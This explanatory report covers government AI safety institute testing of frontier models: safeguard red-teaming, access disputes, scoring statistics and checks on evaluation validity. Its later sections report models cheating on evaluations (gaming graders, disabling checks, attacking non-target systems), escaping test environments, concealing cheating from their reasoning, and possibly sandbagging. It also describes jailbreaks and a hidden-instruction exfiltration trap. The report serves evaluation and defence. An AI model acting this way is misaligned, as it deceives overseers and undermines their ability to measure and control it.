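AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so a finding that came too late for one release could still help the next. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. They met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems to help AISI follow up on its findings.

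AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's configuration or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its filters for harmful content. AISI had also discovered several universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. OpenAI used these to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

By the end of this period, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried these methods would probably lose their account before finishing.

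Anthropic had both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get harmful help from a model. Testing began before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards. Anthropic patched several weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped one attack but not similar ones. Daily contact with Anthropic at critical times helped the testers learn the system well enough to find complicated faults.

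NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the companies had improved their security as a result of this work. However, both NIST and AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. These posts describe specific changes and include failures that the companies had no obligation to admit. But neither company gave success rates for attacks on its safeguards before and after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

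### What developers report in system cards

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their systems. The public often first learns from a system card that an institute has tested a model. The developer writes the card and so decides how much of the institute's findings to include.

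Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, published in October 2024, mentions the joint UK-US test in one sentence, which records only that it took place. The institutes later disclosed in their own report that they had defeated the safeguards in most cases.

More recent cards include findings but do not always name the organisation that made them. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that an external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated test environment and read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The card does not name the partner, so readers cannot check whether the partner agreed with that rating. The partner was presumably not AISI, which did not have the model before release.

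OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in the same month. AISI had found that Astra would still take actions outside the scope of its task, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* by the market research firm Futurum Group. OpenAI released the model despite this finding. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded the section on the limits of its safety tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

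In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cyber security work. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities rather than to an institute's finding.

In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the White House had requested the limit because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The published reasons do not link the request to a particular test result, though the White House may well have relied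 on government tests.

The best-documented effect of institute findings is on safeguards. Companies have publicly named the weaknesses, the institutes that found them and the fixes that followed. There is no comparable public record of a finding that delayed or stopped a release. Such cases may exist, since a company that postpones a launch by a week has little reason to announce why.

### The interruption of September 2026

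Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not been able to test before release. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model for the time being. Ticong points out that AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, despite a similar restriction.

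Politico reported an explanation on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model".

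By then the companies had released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly's later article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), reports that the request covered all three.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The usual figure of 17 days is counted from the day the request became public. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for 23 days by then.

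### Voluntary or mandatory access

Critics of voluntary testing object that it lets the developer decide the timing and scope. A company can offer a model only a few days before launch, withhold the version without safeguards, or leave a model out altogether. The institute may then learn least about the least cooperative companies. Events in September 2026 showed another weakness, which is that a foreign government could interrupt the UK's access simply by asking.

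Participation is sometimes less free than the word "voluntary" suggests. The 30-day access window in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes companies limiting their releases at the government's request before the promised process existed. Sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* said that by August companies needed government approval for the partners who would get early access to their most advanced models, though the White House still called the arrangement voluntary.

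Supporters reply that voluntary agreements have given institutes earlier and deeper access than any current legal duty. No UK or US law requires a company to share unfinished safeguards, meet government testers every week or build special versions of its product for them. The EU's code of practice provides for external evaluators, but this involves much less than the months of joint work that AISI and OpenAI did in 2025. A law can easily require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers explain where they think the model is weak, especially if a regulator could use the answer against them.

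This is a good argument for keeping the agreements but a weaker one against adding a legal minimum, because it compares voluntary access at its best with the law as it stands now. A statute could guarantee testers a helpful-only version of a model and a fixed number of weeks, and companies could still offer more. But some companies might stop at the minimum, and the institutes could then lose some of the cooperation that led to the 2025 fixes.

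Some of the companies now want the government to have a larger role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring the leading developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company would solve much of the timing problem, because they could follow a model through its development instead of waiting for the company to hand it over.

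David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to the disadvantage of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already has testing teams and years of experience with the institutes, while a newcomer would have to build all this from nothing. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large sacrifice for an advantage over smaller rivals. Sacks's charge would be hard to answer if the leading companies wrote the tests, but much weaker if a public body wrote them and small developers were exempt from the law.

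## From task scores to a statement about capability

Testing a model gives an institute a table of scores that few officials could use on its own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on nine capability benchmarks, ranging from 21% on ExploitBench to 99% on a set of school mathematics problems. CAISI summarized the cyber results by saying that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities are similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Officials can use this comparison because defenders had by then spent several months seeing what people could do with Opus 4.6.

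CAISI could not have reached its conclusion about capability by averaging the scores, because a model's average depends on how hard its tasks were, and different models have taken different tests. The cyber comparison, for example, also uses two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. A weak model tested on simple tasks could easily have a higher average than a strong model tested on hard ones.

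### Ability, difficulty and the 400-point scale

CAISI estimates capability from task scores using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Examiners use one table of answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI does the same with AI models and tasks, giving each model a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty. The gap between the two numbers determines the odds that the model will solve the task.

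Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 91% chance means odds of about 10. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. The matching formula for the probability of success, P, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

Suppose a set of tasks all have a difficulty of 1,000. For a model with an ability of 1,000, the exponent is zero, so P is 1/(1 + 1) and the model solves half the tasks. For a model with an ability of 1,400, the exponent is −1, so P is 1/(1 + 0.1) and the model solves about 91% of them.

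The effect of the same 400 points depends on the model's starting success rate. A model that solves 1% of a set of equally hard tasks would solve about 9% with 400 more points, and a model that solves 90% would solve about 99%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the *probability* of solving a task. That is nearly right for tasks the model rarely solves, but impossible for tasks it already solves half the time.

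CAISI puts the results of all its models into one table and finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit them. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. CAISI doesn't have to run every model on every test, because two models with no tasks in common can be compared through a third that was run on both sets. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its scale of overall ability, and made a separate scale for cyber. It ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of a capture-the-flag benchmark, and used the method to estimate a score of 32% on the whole benchmark.

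The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score. In CAISI's results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57% to 41%, but trailed it on capture-the-flag challenges, 66% to 71%. No single number can describe both results. CAISI says it chose this simple version partly because it predicts results well, and a single score is a sensible way to track progress over time. But an official worried about attacks on browsers should look at the ExploitBench score itself.

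### The test and the tasks it stands for

Every score also has a margin of error, and its correct size depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

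Suppose a model always answers the same 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, since every new run would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, because it might score higher or lower on a different 100 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of four percentage points and a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%. A second model that always scores 84% is better on this test but may not be better on another set of similar questions.

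Officials nearly always want generalized accuracy, because they are not interested in those 100 questions in particular. Evaluators often publish scores without specifying whether they estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The simplest way to estimate generalized accuracy is to average the question scores. Keller and colleagues show that a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can often give a more precise estimate. Like item response theory, a GLMM calculates the odds of a correct answer from a model's ability and a question's difficulty. But it treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually one with a bell-curve distribution. Researchers can then estimate how much difficulty varies in that population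 and use this to predict how a model would do on questions nobody has written yet.

The researchers tried the method on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks. The GLMM gave roughly the same accuracy estimates as averaging, with narrower intervals, but it needs more assumptions. If the questions are a poor sample of the tasks that matter, a narrow interval can still be wrong.

A GLMM also separates consistent failure on particular questions from varying results on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about formal logic. They tended to produce the same result each time they attempted a given table problem, but were less consistent on the logic problems. This difference matters for misuse because an attacker can try again if a model fails at random, but needs a better model if it always fails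 at the same step.

In one of the benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Institutes that sort tasks into levels such as "apprentice" and "expert" should therefore be careful, because levels based on human experience may not reflect how hard the tasks are for a model. UK AISI has developed statistical tools including HiBayES, a framework for analysing grouped results, and optstop, which continues testing only where estimates are still uncertain.

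The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy affects how to read CAISI's own figures. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points. An error of this size results from treating the 16 steps, across 41 vulnerabilities and three attempts, as 1,968 independent yes-or-no results. But the steps are not independent, since an agent that cannot trigger a fault will not get far with exploiting it. For estimating how well GLM-5.2 exploits browser vulnerabilities in general, the sample size is closer to 41 than to 1,968, and the margin of error could be several times larger.

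Even repeating the same test can change a score by more than the stated error. Two weeks after CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment with AISI. Small differences in how the institutes ran the test may explain the change.

### Reading the Kimi K3 assessment

In that July 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the most recent leading models in cyber ability but above GLM-5.2. They did not name the US models in the comparison. The table shows the main results. The US score on ExploitBench is the average reported by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

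| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model ran code of its own choosing, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the range "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes also counted how often a model completed the whole range. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. This result is the easiest to explain to a minister but the least precise, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

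A binomial interval shows how imprecise a measured success rate is by giving the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the number of successes. For one success in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. A model that completes the range 44.5% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of completing it no more than once in ten attempts. For six successes the interval runs from 26.2% to 87.8%, and for seven from 34.8% to 93.3%. A true rate of 40% lies within all three intervals.

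But models with overlapping intervals can still differ in ability, so it is better to compare them directly with Fisher's exact test. If Kimi K3 and the model with six successes had the same underlying success rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. For the model with seven successes, the figure is about 2%. A real difference is therefore likely, but these counts alone are not strong evidence of a large one.

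The other measures make the case much stronger. The average step reached also uses information from failed attempts, and Kimi K3's average was about 11 steps behind those of the leading US models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in all 41 cases, which suggests a true success rate below about 9%, while the leading models succeeded on nearly half of the vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 was therefore far behind on two quite different skills, exploiting a browser and finding a way through a company network.

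The evidence that Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 is weaker, though Kimi K3 scored higher on both tests. If all the steps in ExploitBench were equally hard, the rise from 24% to 32% would be worth about 70 points of ability under the formula, and the rise from 32% to 76% about 330. They are not, so CAISI's full calculation would give different numbers, but Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 was clearly small compared with its distance from the best US models.

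The choice of US models also affects how large the gap looks. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. Both were already public, and Kimi K3's 32% is not far below their scores. An official who read only that Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as "leading US models" could easily have thought it trailed every strong American model by that much.

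The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore measures underlying ability. In practice, a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

A fair summary for an official would be that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, while the best US models do so more often than not. Even occasional success is a concern, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap, with AISI estimating that a full-length run on this range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. On a real network, though, the first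 failures might alert the defenders.

### Months behind the frontier

AISI and others also express the gap between open and closed models in months, because officials planning defences often find time more useful than score points. To estimate this gap, researchers test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two sets of tests. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to those that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

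The second was the range "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The lower figure in the estimate of four to seven months comes from short tasks and the upper one from a long attack, so the spread is not a margin of error around one measurement. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it could not keep to a long plan.

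DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the headline less well. It matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models. It therefore trailed the best models there by more than seven months.

CAISI matched models in a similar way, but on its scale of ability. It said GLM-5.2 is similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber, which implies a lag of four months. For overall ability, it compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. CAISI's charts also have a straight trend line through the US models, starting with o1, that were each more capable than every earlier US model. Readers can use such a line to convert points into months. For example, if it rises by 50 points a month, a model 200 points below it is four months behind. The shaded band around the line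 shows how uncertain the trend is.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and has a version for cyber security. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, had scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 162, so Epoch AI concluded that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

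Epoch AI's figure looks worse for open models than AISI's, but the two figures measure slightly different things. AISI measured the lag between release dates, whereas Epoch AI appears to have counted back from October. By the second method, the lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. If no better open model had followed GLM-5.2, its four-month lag on AISI's short tasks would have grown to eight months by October. The two groups also tested different models on different tasks. Their results are therefore not good evidence that the gap widened between July and October.

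A third estimate, from Lyptus Research, is based on how long a human would take to do the tasks a model can complete. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. This task length has also been doubling roughly every 5.7 months, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

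Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability are often smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in December.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
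| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on one cyber range | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on all benchmarks | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on its general index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

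The result also depends on whether the developers could have seen the tasks. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's software results show a similar pattern. On a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private one that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on the private benchmark CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The private test may measure a different skill, but officials should be wary of any estimate that relies on public tests alone.

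All these estimates describe how long open models took to catch up in the past, and matching the next advance may take more or less time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat them.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four months to its release and five to the publication of its weights.

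AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". It was about the same as in July, but the model that anyone could download was much more capable, and that level of ability matters more to a hospital than the gap does. Epoch AI had already found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

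## How institutes check that a result is valid

Estimates of how capable a model is, or how many months it trails another, are only as accurate as the scores behind them. A score can be too low because the testers stopped the model too early, or too high because the model found the answer online or the grading program gave it credit by mistake. Margins of error cover only chance variation, so institutes have to check for these faults separately.

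### Too little computing power

An AI agent works by reading and writing text, which testers count in tokens, or pieces of words. Its reasoning, commands and tool outputs all use tokens, and every test sets some kind of limit. Researchers call the computing power a model uses while working on a task *test-time compute*, to distinguish it from the computing power used to train the model.

Until late 2025, a higher limit on tokens or turns made little difference, because a model that did not solve a task early usually got stuck. AISI and the security company Irregular then tried much higher limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose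 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain cost roughly twice as much as the one before. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A single attempt is cheap, but an institute has to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, for every model.

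In July AISI also measured how the token limit affects the length of task a model can handle. *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

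An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks officials worry about. No model completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens do not help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cyber security. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above what evaluators usually set.

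| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

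The first two averages are rough because the spread around each was almost as large as the average, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems.

AISI's July summary reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which differs from the table because the two comparisons start from different token limits. AISI compared 10 million tokens with 1 million, while the table starts from limits that were already high. An official who hears that more computing power raises scores by a quarter should ask what limit applied to the earlier scores.

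In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Users usually cannot provide such feedback on hard questions, so the higher figure overstates what most of them would get. The feedback is more realistic in AISI's cyber tests, because an attacker's agent can often detect whether a break-in has worked.

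AISI now tests leading models at several token limits and checks whether the success rate is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the score is only a minimum. Long runs are expensive, so researchers are trying to predict their results from short ones. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* takes 535 runs, five on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Just 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and institutes need that information when they look for new dangers.

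### Cheating

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that a model takes to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

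The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models' cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model strongly influences how often it cheats.

In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. One model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

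CAISI had found similar behaviour in its old test records. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, divide cheating into two kinds: *solution contamination*, in which a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, in which it passes the marking program's checks without doing the task.

CAISI published examples of both. GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of a hacking challenge and copied the hidden text from it. GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. o4-mini had to fix a fault that made a check in a program fail, but switched off the check instead.

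Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. It accounted for 0.3% of the records on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench. AISI's rates look much higher, but AISI counted attempts, which CAISI found were much more common than successes.

Even so, 4.8% is enough to distort a comparison. CAISI examined 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and several models had found the same loopholes in a few of them. With only 15 tasks, finding a loophole in one can add almost seven percentage points to a model's score.

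Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit it, and in less than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

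### Reading transcripts

Institutes check a result mainly by analysing the transcript, the full record of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. Transcripts reveal faults that make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty tool use.

One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, so both institutes use AI models to review them first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the center developed its system. Staff first had the models flag anything suspicious, such as any internet search, then checked the flags by hand and refined the models' instructions. CAISI combines the judgments of several models. It also gives the models each task's intended solution, which made them much better at recognising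 unintended solutions.

AISI tested its own monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, and measured how often it missed them. This is a good test of whether the monitor catches familiar tricks, but not new ones. AISI also has people read transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. It can't be more certain because its records would not include cheating that nobody noticed.

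Evaluators can also make cheating harder. CAISI decided to run its coding tests without internet access and to restrict access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench instructions forbade models to look up further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. They also did not say that the model had to use the vulnerability. If one model follows an unclear rule and another ignores it, their scores partly reflect that difference as well as their ability.

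The AI Security Institute had left internet access on in the tests that led to the 2026 incident because real attackers have it.

### Leaked answers and models that notice a test

Limiting internet access doesn't stop a model from using answers it saw in training, so institutes rely on hidden tasks to address that problem. NIST's new testing programme, which uses unpublished data, will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will therefore not soon resolve doubts about cyber or biology scores.

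Hidden answers also need good security. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The Decoder reports that they were trying to get the solution to a benchmark.

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. It might be more careful than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network (NAAIMES), advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being tested and to discuss how this might affect the result. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet know how to measure that.

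Test environments can reveal a lot to the model being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI ran an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute and one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Realistic tasks and tools reduce such clues. AISI has also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. None of the checks in general use can rule out sandbagging, so a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

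### Graders and the joint testing exercises

When a language model grades another model's answers, evaluators compare a sample of its grades with human grades. Some of the best public evidence on how often these model graders err comes from three joint exercises by members of the International Network. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their safety results are only indicative.

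The first was a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.

The second tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU, but not the US, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and each participant then marked the answers in languages its staff knew well.

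People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

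Differences in local law also caused problems. Canadian staff assessed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request, though correctly translated, was no longer harmful.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing conversations to testing agents. The UK led a strand on cyber security, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singapore strand, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two unnamed models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden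 instructions to send the user's data to a stranger.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, far below the rates in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but they warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The scoring is another reason for caution. In some of the innocent tasks, an agent that could not operate its tools received the same failing grade as one that leaked a password. The total also included answers that nobody could assess because of a technical fault. Agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks in English because they could not carry them out, so part of the low "safety" score reflects a lack of skill.

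Judges did worse with agents than with conversations. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, for example when an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Errors of this size can change a conclusion. If a judge wrongly passed a quarter of all tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 23% would appear to pass 48%.

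People also disagreed with one another about whether it was acceptable for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts.

Two institutes varied the method to find out what affected the results. France's institute noticed that the judge had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It replaced that question with one about whether the agent's tools had failed. South Korea's institute tested one model at eleven levels of randomness, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. The exception was on fraud, where the institute could not tell whether the larger model behaved worse or the judge had mislabelled its answers.

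Some agents noticed that the tasks were not real. In English, this happened at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one. One agent made up an identity for a social security application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

Neither exercise was a full replication, in which a second institute repeats a test independently. The second exercise came closest, with Japan and Australia rerunning the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Independent runs are valuable because an institute may not notice something unusual about its own runs. CAISI, for example, had been giving models internet access on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators did not. It discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had published.

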